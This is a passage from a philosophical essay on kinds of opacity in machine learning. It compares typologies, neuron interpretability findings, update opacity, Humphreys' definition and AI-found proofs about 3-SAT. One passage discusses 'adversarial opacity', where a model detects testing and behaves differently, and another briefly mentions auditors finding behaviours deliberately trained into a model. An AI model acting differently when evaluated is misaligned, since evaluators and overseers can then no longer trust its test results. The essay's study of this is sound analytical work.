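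Facchini and Termine also claim that access, link and semantic opacity are logically independent, so that none is necessary or sufficient for another. The secret loan formula casts some doubt on this claim. Applicants who cannot see the formula also cannot tell what its numbers mean, so they seem to face both access and semantic opacity. Facchini and Termine can reply that semantic opacity comes from the format in which a system stores information, and that the format here is readable. This reply works, but it makes the cause of the ignorance part of the definition. A formal definition that records only what an agent fails to know cannot distinguish the two forms in this case, because the applicants know neither the formula nor its meaning.

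Facchini and Termine also write that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever someone cannot interpret the levels of the model that matter for understanding the phenomenon. For a scientist in that position, semantic opacity is sufficient for link opacity, so the claim that the forms are independent holds at best for the forms in general.

The two taxonomies cut the same cases differently, and neither is simply a finer version of the other:

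| Case | Creel | Facchini and Termine |
|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps its loan formula secret | Set aside | Access |
| The code drops the remainder of a division | Structural | Access, at the level of the program |
| A cosmic ray flips a bit | Run | Access, at the level of execution |
| Nobody can say what the digit reader's hidden units detect | Functional | Semantic |
| A readable decision tree reveals no mechanism | No place | Link |

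### What single neurons mean

Whether a network's internal values have any meaning is partly an empirical question. Facchini and Termine held that they have no standard meaning, and Boge similarly describes the parameters as devoid of content. The research on neurons that Cammarata started in October 2026 tests both claims.

Cammarata's essay gives a rough estimate for one language model, Qwen3-32B. It counts the positive and negative values of each neuron separately, because a neuron can have a different function in each range. About 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models and methods were different, so the two figures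 are not directly comparable.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool listed unrelated jobs for it, but the tool's analysis covered only the preceding words, and the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". Cammarata also followed neurons through training and saw them take on more jobs. One that began by detecting the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its jobs were arbitrary.

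Shone and Dunlap found that neurons had also looked arbitrary because researchers had described them by what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 fires for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the model's output (the program is called John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They read these outputs with the J-lens, a technique for listing the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the averages the J-lens relies on, and offer an improved version.

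Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They compare this to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. A neuron's description should therefore be tested by whether it predicts anything.

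The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues collected do fairly well on this test. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this task was easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and have a model simulate its strong activations from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. Invented meanings would probably fail the last two tests. But the descriptions are most precise when a neuron fires strongly, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

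There is also evidence from outside this group. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate concepts. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on neurons are less faithful and harder to understand than explanations based on combinations of neurons. Cammarata traces similar trouble in another early image model, InceptionV1, to faults in its architecture. After ordinary improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Similar faults may explain the AlexNet result, but evidence from a different network can't establish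 that.

Facchini and Termine's claim now looks too strong for the neurons of current language models. It still holds for a single parameter considered alone, but the same is true of the loan model, where −0.03 means something only because "income" and "risk" do. If two connected neurons have interpretable roles, the strength of the connection measures how much one contributes to the other. Researchers have to discover these meanings and may be wrong about them, whereas in a hand-written program the programmer chooses them. Content opacity in a language model is therefore better understood as a lack of research and tools than as a permanent feature of numbers without meaning.

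Inferential opacity has changed much less, because larger models need more neurons at once, as inneratom-ai found. A catalogue of neurons also doesn't describe a language model's attention layers, which carry information from one word to another.

Practical trials have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons that seemed suited to detecting harmful text. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so choosing neurons by their descriptions missed something that mattered for the task. Neurons did help an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the original aim of interpretability was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour,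 and notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the new methods work on models with unpublished architectures.

None of this affects link opacity. Suppose researchers found a neuron in the biologist's deep network that fires exactly when mutation A is present and mutation B is absent. The network would then be about as readable as the decision tree, but the biologist would still not know how the mutation causes the disease.

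## Attempts at a full list of sources

None of these typologies contains all the others. Burrell's does not cover a readable decision tree that reveals no mechanism, and Creel sets secrecy aside. Mann and colleagues therefore tried to list all the causes of opacity found in the literature. They complain that some earlier writers treat only one aspect of opacity, and that those who name several sources choose different ones. None of the overviews they compared included lost knowledge, missing tools or lack of resources.

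The complaint is fair to the overviews but less fair to Humphreys. The criticism of him is that his definition depends on the agent's limitations, and that removing those limitations is not always the best way to deal with opacity. But a definition can identify opaque systems correctly without recommending a remedy.

### Eight sources under three headings

Architectural opacity comes from the structure of the system. One source is complexity, which depends on how many parts a system has and how they interact. Nobody can keep hundreds of lines of code in mind at once, and feedback loops or kludges can make a much shorter program hard to follow. The other source is foreign representation. A network may represent "tree" as activity spread over many units, a strange format for familiar content. But some AI systems respond to subtle patterns that mean nothing to people, and Mann and colleagues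 suggest we may need new concepts to describe them.

Analytical opacity arises when people lack what they need to analyse a system. They may lack skills or background knowledge, as Burrell's technically illiterate users do. They may lack tools, such as software that maps how a large program's modules connect. Or they may lack resources, for instance when a method for explaining a model exists but needs more computing power, time or money than they have.

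Socio-technical opacity comes from the way people organise their work. Under epistemic dependence, people rely on colleagues whose contributions they cannot assess, as programmers do when they use someone else's code library without looking inside. Knowledge can also disappear, as is happening with COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. Many business applications still run on it, but most curricula dropped it decades ago and the last generation of COBOL programmers is retiring, so companies struggle to find anyone who can maintain the old code. The remaining source is intentional concealment, which can be benevolent, as when a simple interface spares users the details. When a company buries an important fact under a mass of irrelevant information, the source is concealment if it did so on purpose and complexity if it did so by accident.

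Mann and colleagues admit that the entries overlap. Suppose a programmer patches a COBOL payroll program with a kludge. The patch makes the program more complex, her colleagues depend on her to understand it, and when she retires the knowledge is lost. The overlap does little harm to someone who has to fix the program, because it gives them several remedies to try. But it makes the test of separation harder, as with Northpointe's withheld or lost formula. To tell missing skill from lost knowledge, a definition has to consider whether anyone else can still read the code.

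### Whether link opacity needs its own entry

Mann and colleagues leave link opacity out of their list of eight because they regard it as a consequence of complexity combined with foreign representation. Facchini and Termine hold that link opacity is independent of the other forms. The biologist's decision tree supports Facchini and Termine's view, since it is link-opaque without being complex or using a foreign representation.

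Mann and colleagues' second answer is that people can also reduce link opacity by learning more about the phenomenon, which amounts to acquiring missing knowledge. But their remedies for missing knowledge, such as education or deferring to experts, work only when somebody else has it, so they don't help if no biologist has discovered the mechanism yet.

Part of the disagreement is about what "link opacity" covers. Mann and colleagues' example is uncertainty about which parts of a model represent which parts of the world. If the term meant only that, their reduction would be plausible and the tree would not be link-opaque, since everyone knows which mutation each symbol stands for. Facchini and Termine also include a model's failure to supply causes, mechanisms or laws, and the reduction fails for these cases. A checklist for testing definitions should keep link opacity, because dropping it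 would decide in advance that a system's relation to the world is irrelevant to opacity.

### When the model changes

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for cases like the loan form that scored 0.794 on Monday and 0.61 on Tuesday. The definition concerns experts who inspect the model and still cannot say why its output differs from the previous version's. In one example, a doctor enters identical data for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily right, since an update can improve a model overall but make it worse for some patients. Hatherley also cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which updates disrupted users' sense of when to trust a system, and people and system together performed much worse.

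Hatherley classes update opacity as a subtype of inference-opacity, Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a model gives an output for an input. The loan model shows a difficulty with this, because an update can be opaque even when the current model has no inference-opacity. Suppose retraining changed b from 3 to 2.4 and w₁ from −0.03 to −0.04, and left w₂ unchanged. For the 30-year-old who earns 30,000 euros, the score is now 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45, which gives a risk of 0.61. An engineer with both versions can attribute 0.6 of the 0.9 drop in the score to b and 0.3 to the heavier weight on income. But if the bank overwrote the old values, the engineer can't explain the change, despite understanding the current model perfectly.

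Ferrario and Hatherley have since described update opacity as a form of Facchini and Termine's access opacity that concerns change over time. This fits the overwritten loan model better, because the engineer lacks access to the old version. With deep networks, having both versions may not be enough to understand the change. Hatherley points out that the usual explanation methods, such as a map of the areas of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis, describe one version at a time. Researchers could build a method to compare two versions, but it would probably only approximate the real change.

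The definition also doesn't cover differences between versions in use at the same time. Hatherley describes two hospitals that start with the same system and update it on their own patients' data, after which the same symptoms lead to different diagnoses on the same day. Neither hospital's version came before the other's. Saying "another version" instead of referring to the previous one would easily fix this.

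Update opacity describes something people don't know rather than why they don't know it, so it is not really a ninth cause beside Mann and colleagues' eight. The reason may be lost knowledge, lack of time or lack of skill. It may also be that nobody ever recorded what changed, which fits none of the eight well. Knowledge can only be lost if someone once had it, and a bank that could easily have kept a log was careless, not short of tools or resources. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, include carelessness under "accidental" opacity, which covers poor documentation and badly designed interfaces, as at a welfare agency that rejects applicants in unclear language and offers no way to appeal.

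### What no expert can know

Müller sorts opacity by how far it extends. It is "shallow" when, for example, a bank tells an applicant only that the system has rejected their credit card application, though the bank could find out why. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, as with many systems that use machine learning. It is "deep" when the experts cannot possibly know.

Müller's example of deep opacity is anonymised data. Suppose a hospital publishes patient records without names, and someone asks whether anyone could still identify the patients. Analysts can try every method they have, but they cannot try methods that nobody has invented or combine the records with datasets that do not exist yet. People have found ways to identify individuals in many databases that once seemed safe. No new tool would settle the question, because it is about all future tools, so this case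 differs from opacity caused by missing tools.

A technique that Müller himself describes shows that "cannot possibly" is too strong for some data. For example, a survey might ask people whether they have ever missed a loan payment. Each respondent tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say "yes" or "no" at random. Someone who has missed a payment then says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" therefore triples the odds that this person missed a payment, and the answer contains no further information for any future method to extract. Researchers can still estimate p, the true share of people who have missed a payment. If 40 per cent say "yes", then 1/4 + p/2 = 0.4, so p is 30 per cent.

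Here the analysts know in advance what they cannot learn from the data. They had to add the coin tosses before collecting the answers, and Müller thinks avoiding deep opacity in general would take massive changes to how people handle data. So deep opacity affects most existing data, but it is not inevitable.

### Newer lists for language models and agents

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of COMPAS to the safety promises of leading AI companies, and finds six forms of opacity. Two resemble Burrell's secrecy and scale, except that scale can now refer to a regulator's workload. For example, the FDA, the American drug regulator, can review each of the more than 1,250 AI medical devices it has authorised, but the whole collection strains its staff. "Regulatory" opacity arises when standards bodies turn a legal term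 such as "fairness" into technical specifications and change its meaning in the process. "Epistemic" opacity arises when a field lacks a trusted method of checking. Tests can show that an AI model has an ability but not that it lacks one, whereas nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges.

The other two forms are the most distinctive. In "adversarial" opacity, a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, so an evaluator who has all the model's weights and training logs may still not know how it will behave in use. In "self-referential" opacity, a company writes its own safety rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. Rost argues that disclosure does not work for these two forms because the party under scrutiny can respond to it or controls it. But Rost also says that disclosure does not help with epistemic opacity, where nobody is responding to anything, so its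 failure does not clearly separate these two forms from the others.

Adversarial opacity is a good candidate for a longer list. Mann and colleagues' concealment is something institutions do, and extending it to a model would mean crediting the model with intentions. Saying that evaluators lack a tool for predicting behaviour outside tests is true, but doesn't explain why tests, the ordinary tool, fail. Self-referential opacity is a weaker candidate. Rost concedes that its problem is the absence of an independent overseer and not really missing information, so it seems better to call it a lack of accountability.

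AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, have prompted further additions. Yin et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that agents create new levels of opacity because no person takes part in the intermediate steps. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, define "capability opacity" as the absence of a structured account of what an agent can access, remember, change, delegate and prove afterwards. A list of an agent's software components may show that it can use a web browser, but not whether it can send an email without approval. As a remedy, Dutta and Moharir propose a standard inventory of such powers, which they tried on 13 agents whose code is public. As with the bank that kept no log, the information was missing because nobody had written it down in a usable form, not because it was secret.

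People now also use the word "opacity" for things other than AI systems. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes five "opacity mechanisms" in workplaces where people use AI to write and to follow meetings. One is "vulnerability opacity": the AI removes the hesitations from a worker's message that would have prompted a colleague to help. The colleague lacks important information about the worker, not about how the AI works. Deciding whether this is a kind of opacity in machine learning requires an account of what opacity is, which a list of kinds cannot provide.

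### Can a list be exhaustive?

Mann and colleagues call their taxonomy only a starting point, Facchini and Termine call theirs partial, and Rost acknowledges that a larger sample might reveal more types. Their caution is justified, because listing some causes doesn't rule out others. The Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that language models will create new sources of opacity as organisations build them into their practices.

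Adding "anything else" to the end of any list would make it exhaustive, but that entry would be useless for the cases that fall under it. Dividing the cases by a yes-or-no question is more informative. For example, if someone does not know how a system works, either they could find out or they could not. Herrera and Calderón distinguish accidental opacity, which is avoidable, from "per se" opacity, which is intrinsic to complicated models. Their distinction does not quite cover every case. An applicant who cannot read the published loan formula fits neither category, because the formula is not secret or badly designed, and its three parameters are not intrinsically hard to understand.

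Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle, and say that virtually all systems trained on large datasets have both. A system can have both because its different aspects can be opaque in different ways, so each aspect has to be classified separately. Their reasons for opacity in principle include mathematics that people do not know "yet", which prevents anyone from understanding the system now but may not always do so.

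The word "could" is vague until we specify the means available, such as the documents an auditor may demand, the tools that exist today and a month of work. Once these are fixed, the division is exhaustive, because the auditor either could find the answer with them or could not. If we then add more means, "could" stays true, but "could not" may become false, as it may for language models if the recent work on neurons holds up. Only a proof that covers every possible means, like the calculation for the coin-toss survey, makes "could not" permanent.

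Even with the means fixed, dividing cases by whether a person could understand the system does little to identify remedies. Loomis could have understood his COMPAS score if the company had disclosed a simple formula, and an applicant could understand the loan formula after a few lessons. A list of causes distinguishes these cases, but this division counts both as "could", even though the remedies are a court order and teaching, respectively.

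The two approaches can be combined. Ferrario and Hatherley's account of how update opacity arises suggests three questions in sequence. Does the information exist in usable form? If so, can the agent get it? If so, can the agent understand it? The sequence is exhaustive because the answer to at least one question must be "no" for anyone who lacks understanding. Lost knowledge and missing records belong under the first question, secrecy and lack of time under the second, and lack of skill and foreign representation under the third. The list of causes under each question would remain open, but any newly discovered cause would fit under one of them.

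Any list of sources depends on what "opacity" means, and Beisbart (2026) sees two options. We can use it as an umbrella term for whatever makes it difficult to achieve various things with machine learning, or reserve it for one specific problem that explains much of the difficulty. With the broad meaning, the list grows whenever people want to achieve something new. The narrow meaning could yield a closed list, but only by excluding some cases that people now call opaque.

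### The nine forms

The checklist of nine forms keeps opacity as an umbrella term. It reduces Mann and colleagues' eight sources to six by combining missing tools with lack of resources, and epistemic dependence with lost knowledge. It then adds three things that people may not know, whatever the cause: how training produced the model, how the model relates to the world, and why its behaviour changed. Deep opacity has no row because it describes how persistent the ignorance is, and a question about all future methods can go under missing tools. Adversarial opacity can go there too, though it fits less well. Missing records go under lost knowledge because both leave the agent in the same position.

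The list is open-ended, so it is better for refuting a definition of opacity than for confirming one. A definition that misses any of the nine rows is incomplete, but one that fits them all could still miss a form of opacity nobody has described.

| Form | Source | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Burrell | Northpointe keeps the COMPAS formula secret. |
| Missing skill | Burrell | A bank publishes its loan formula, but an applicant cannot read formulas. |
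| Scale | Burrell | A company publishes a trillion parameters, more than anyone could read. |
| Foreign representation | Mann and colleagues | Nobody can say what a hidden unit in the digit reader detects. |
| Training history | Boge | A bank buys a loan formula without any record of how training produced it. |
| Link to the world | Facchini and Termine | A readable decision tree predicts a disease but reveals no mechanism. |
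| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | Mann and colleagues | The last employee who could read a COBOL payroll program retires. |
| Missing tools or resources | Mann and colleagues | An auditor has the model but cannot afford the computing time to analyse it. |
| Change over time | Hatherley | The same loan form scores 0.794 on Monday and 0.61 on Tuesday, and the employee cannot say why. |

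## Opacity as not knowing what is relevant

Paul Humphreys' definition of opacity is older than any of these lists, and he wrote it with computer simulations in mind. The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few, if any, new philosophical problems. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys replied that scientists now depend on calculations whose details no person can know, which had never happened before the 1940s.

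A process is opaque to an agent who does not, at the time, know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys adds a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the agent's nature makes knowing them all impossible. If E is the set of relevant elements and K(X, t) is everything that agent X knows at time t, the two conditions are:

opaque to X at t: something in E is missing from K(X, t)

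essentially opaque to X: given X's nature, K(X, t) can never contain all of E

For the toy loan model, suppose E has six members: b, w₁, w₂, the applicant's income and age, and the formula that turns the score into a risk. The process is opaque to an applicant who knows all of these except w₂, and equally opaque to one who knows none, because the definition has no degrees. Humphreys says readers can define partial and full opacity if they like. The loan model is not essentially opaque, since anyone could learn six items, but Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque.

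### Process, agent, time, "know" and "relevant"

Humphreys takes a process to be something that happens. He insists that a file of code is not a simulation until a machine runs it. The loan model therefore involves several processes, including the training that set its parameters and the scoring of each application.

The agent need not be human. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that Humphreys allowed for computer-based science that machines could follow and people could not. Philosophers often call simulations opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart (2021) suggests in *Opacity thought through* taking this to mean opaque to a scientist of average ability.

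Because the definition refers to time, a process can stop being opaque when the agent learns something. A minor drawback is that a process also counts as opaque when the agent simply hasn't looked yet. If an engineer joins the bank on Monday and first opens the file on Tuesday, the process is opaque to them for one day, although nothing prevents them from reading three numbers. Beisbart avoids this result by requiring a barrier to finding something out, so merely not having found it out doesn't count as opacity.

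Humphreys is less clear about what the agent has to know about each element. Beisbart asks whether it is enough to know that the element exists, or whether the agent must also know what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, and whether the result is correct. An applicant who has read the bank's published formula knows the value of w₁ but may not know what it does. Whether the model is opaque to this applicant depends on which kind of knowledge Humphreys meant.

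The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "relevant". Humphreys says in a footnote that this depends on the kind of process. In his example from mathematics, one reader may need a certain step to be convinced of a theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention. But both are reading the same proof, so the kind of process can't explain the difference. Beisbart thinks relevance depends on what an investigation is for. If it depended instead on each agent's interests, a clerk who does not care how the loan score comes about would have no relevant elements to miss, and even the most complicated model would, oddly, be transparent to that clerk. Greif also finds that in many cases no general standard settles what is relevant.

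Beisbart adds a dilemma about the size of the elements. One can describe a climate simulation as a few large steps, such as calculating the state of the climate for each year. These steps are relevant, but scientists know their results from the output. One can also describe the simulation as billions of additions. Nobody can know all of these, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The simulation would not be opaque on either description. The dilemma is less serious than it looks, because some elements between these extremes are both numerous and relevant. For example, each of a climate model's kludges is small, but any of them may affect the result.

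In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a repair that avoids the question of size. They treat a computation as an argument for its output and call it opaque to agents who cannot survey all its steps. The idea comes from a debate about the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Its first proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for anyone to check by hand in a reasonable time. Such a computation is too long to check however someone divides it up. The repair makes the definition clearer but also narrows it to the problem of checking whether a calculation is correct.

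### Why following every step may not be enough

Humphreys had earlier put more weight on speed. According to a review of his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, he counted a process as opaque when it runs too fast for people to follow in detail, or when no explicit algorithm links its inputs to its outputs. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. A person can redo the loan calculation in two minutes, however quickly the bank's computer did it.

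Speed can still matter if we mean the time a person has rather than the time a machine takes. Crooked Timber describes Humphreys' opacity as the inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner". An analysis that takes a month doesn't help a judge who must pass sentence this afternoon. The judge's problem is a lack of resources, and it would remain even if the computer ran a thousand times more slowly.

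Creel's main objection is to Humphreys's suggestion that slowing a process down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. For a long program, this could take more than a lifetime, and even someone who finished might not understand how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter test. He calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the parameters and go through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel considers this an improvement, since it rules out lifetimes of checking and doesn't require anyone to read code line by line. But a person might manage it for one easy input and for no others. It would be strange to call a whole model transparent if the only path anyone can follow is one that immediately ends in an error message. Lipton may have meant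 that a person must be able to follow every path. Creel replies that the number of possible inputs is infinite, and nobody can know that they have covered all the paths without some map of how the program's parts fit together. Their understanding would then come from the map rather than from following each path.

A person could do all the digit reader's multiplications for one image by hand and still be unable to say why the network classified a 4 as a 9. There are 10,250 multiplications, one for each weight. At ten seconds each, they would take about 28 hours, or less than four working days, which is arguably a reasonable time.

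Humphreys was aware of the gap. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. One could defend Humphreys's definition by counting patterns among the steps as relevant elements. A person who had traced every step would then not know everything relevant, and the process would still be opaque, as Creel thinks it should be. This defence works, but "relevant" then has to cover whatever understanding requires, so one can no longer learn from the definition what understanding requires.

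### Opacity as difficulty

Beisbart prefers to include understanding explicitly in the definition of opacity. He imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked every one. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but may not grasp that the first value is the reason for the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. On Humphreys' definition, the simulation is transparent to Susan if the relevant elements are the computations. Beisbart concludes that Humphreys' definition of opacity is too narrow.

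Beisbart himself calls a method opaque to the degree that it is difficult for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with HadCM3, a British climate model which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists could explain this figure through the physics of the computer or through its individual calculations, but both explanations are far too long for anyone to know. A third, much shorter explanation consists of the model's starting conditions, its equations and the fact that the program solves them well enough. Scientists can know all this, but they still cannot say what the figure would have been if the modellers had treated clouds differently. Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, holds that understanding requires this ability to reason about similar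 cases.

A neural network is harder to understand than HadCM3 because nobody wrote equations about handwriting or loans for it to solve, so the short explanation is usually missing. Beisbart's account therefore gives a plausible result for machine learning, and unlike Humphreys', it allows for degrees of opacity. But it handles secrecy less well. A formula with three parameters is difficult to understand only for the people the bank hides it from, so Beisbart's account needs Humphreys' reference to a particular agent to cover them.

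Greif asks whether opacity belongs to the system or to the agent's situation, and reads Humphreys as putting it in the situation. On this reading, even essential opacity is relative: a process is essentially opaque to an agent who has no realistic way around the constraints of the actual world, even if it might not be opaque under other conceivable conditions. Humphreys supports this reading when he writes that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation. Human nature would not have changed, so what is "impossible, given the nature of X" must depend partly on the mathematics available to X.

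Greif also describes a source of opacity that does not depend on complexity. Computers build models of everything from the same few basic operations, so an agent cannot tell from the operations what a model is about. The loan formula could also estimate the risk that a bridge needs repair, with traffic in place of income. An agent could know every number and step without knowing whether they concern borrowers or bridges. In a scale model of a bridge, by contrast, each part resembles what it represents. Humphreys' definition covers this kind of opacity only if an element's meaning counts as relevant.

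### Trust without transparency

Durán is mainly concerned with when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) describes two answers. The first is that people need to see how the algorithm arrived at the output and have reasons to accept that this is what happened. The second, which he calls computational reliabilism, is that the output only needs to come from a reliable system, one whose outputs are right most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical tests, good scientific practice in building and using the system, and the judgment of a research community, none of which requires looking inside the system.

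Durán warns against confusing reliability with high accuracy. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and Ptolemy's model predicted the planets' positions well despite being wrong about how they move.

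Durán's view is a good answer to someone who thinks nobody may rely on an opaque system. It helps a rejected applicant less, because even a system that is usually right makes mistakes, and its general record doesn't explain the applicant's rejection. Durán also suggests that opacity, on either of two common readings, amounts to lacking proper justification for the output. If so, good evidence of reliability would make a black box transparent without anyone learning how it works. Humphreys' definition avoids this strange result, since the agent would still not know the relevant elements.

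### A proof that a computer checked

A mathematical proof shows most clearly that we can have justification without understanding. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies a formula like "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)". With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices, more than a quadrillion for 50 letters. Some algorithms are faster than trying them all, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, every algorithm needs a time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, so each extra letter multiplies this minimum time by a fixed factor.

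On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The model had found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of n times a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows, roughly log log n / √(log n). For large enough n, this exponent is below cn for any positive c. OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Fortnow had not verified the proof, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

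He was justified in that, and needed to understand very little of the proof. Somebody does have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic had found its own refutation, which Lean has also checked. The page for *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, and carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

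Reading the formal proof line by line would be a poor way to understand the rest. In September, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity (2026) that he suspected formal proofs in his field are far longer than the human versions. He also knows from experience that checking steps may not bring understanding. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt that he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing", which put him in much the same position as Beisbart's Susan.

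Both results became easier to understand with time. Fortnow understood Håstad's result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. For the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it took days. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bounds, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to readers who wanted to understand the result. Less than a month after the announcement, Siggy (2026) gave a rough outline on a general blog in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Someone who follows such an outline may grasp the main idea but be unable to spot an error in the proof, so they still depend on Lean and the experts for justification. Understanding does not always come so quickly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI proof of a problem he had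 left open in 2016 is correct, partly because of a reported Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

Humphreys' definition describes part of this well, because it allows the same proof to be opaque to one person and not to another, or to the same person in October but not in November. But the definition applies to a particular process, and a simpler proof is a different process. A reader of O'Donnell's paper may understand why the hypothesis is false and still not know how OpenAI's proof works. This hardly matters in mathematics, since either proof explains the result, but it matters for Loomis because the short rule list that matched COMPAS's accuracy does not explain his score.

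The case also clearly shows that relevance depends on purpose. Szeider worked out from OpenAI's paper that the faster algorithm in its appendix just tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The paper does not state this number. A theorist who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can ignore it, but anyone hoping to solve real problems faster needs to know it first. They could check every step of the proof without learning it.

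### The definition and the nine forms

The definition covers most of the checklist, but several verdicts depend on how we read its terms.

| Form | Does Humphreys' definition count the case as opaque? |
|---|---|
| Concealment | Yes. Loomis does not know how COMPAS weighs the answers. |
| Missing skill | Only if knowing a formula includes knowing what its symbols do. |
| Scale | Yes, if the individual parameters are relevant. |
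| Foreign representation | Only if what a hidden unit detects counts as an element. |
| Training history | Yes, if the process in question is the training. |
| Link to the world | Doubtful. The missing mechanism is in the cell, not in the decision tree. |
| Dependence on others, lost knowledge | Yes. Nobody left at the company knows how the COBOL program works. |
| Missing tools or resources | Yes. The auditor cannot afford to find out what matters. |
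| Change over time | Yes, if the old model's parameters are still relevant on Tuesday. |

The link to the world is the hardest case because the biologist knows every element of the tree's process. The definition covers it only if "process" includes the disease as well as the prediction. The definition covers the other doubtful cases if we read "know" and "relevant" generously, but that reading also classifies some things as opaque that are not. A reader of Crooked Timber asked whether phones and refrigerators are opaque too, since most owners have no idea how they work. Under Humphreys' definition, whether a refrigerator is opaque to its owner depends on whether the workings of the compressor are relevant, which the definition does not specify.

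The definition is much weaker at separating kinds of opacity. In every row where the verdict is yes, it gives the same description: the agent does not know some relevant element. Essential opacity adds one distinction, because it applies to a network with a trillion parameters but not to a secret formula with three. It does not distinguish the secret formula from the COBOL program, or either of them from a published formula that an applicant cannot read. A regulator could make the definition more useful by listing the relevant elements for each kind of agent, such as the facts that affected the decision for an applicant and the parameters for an auditor. The list would show which element the agent does not know, but the regulator would still have to find out why before choosing a remedy, such as a court order to disclose a secret formula or a mathematics course for someone who cannot read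 a published one.

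## Opacity as missing justification for input, procedure or output

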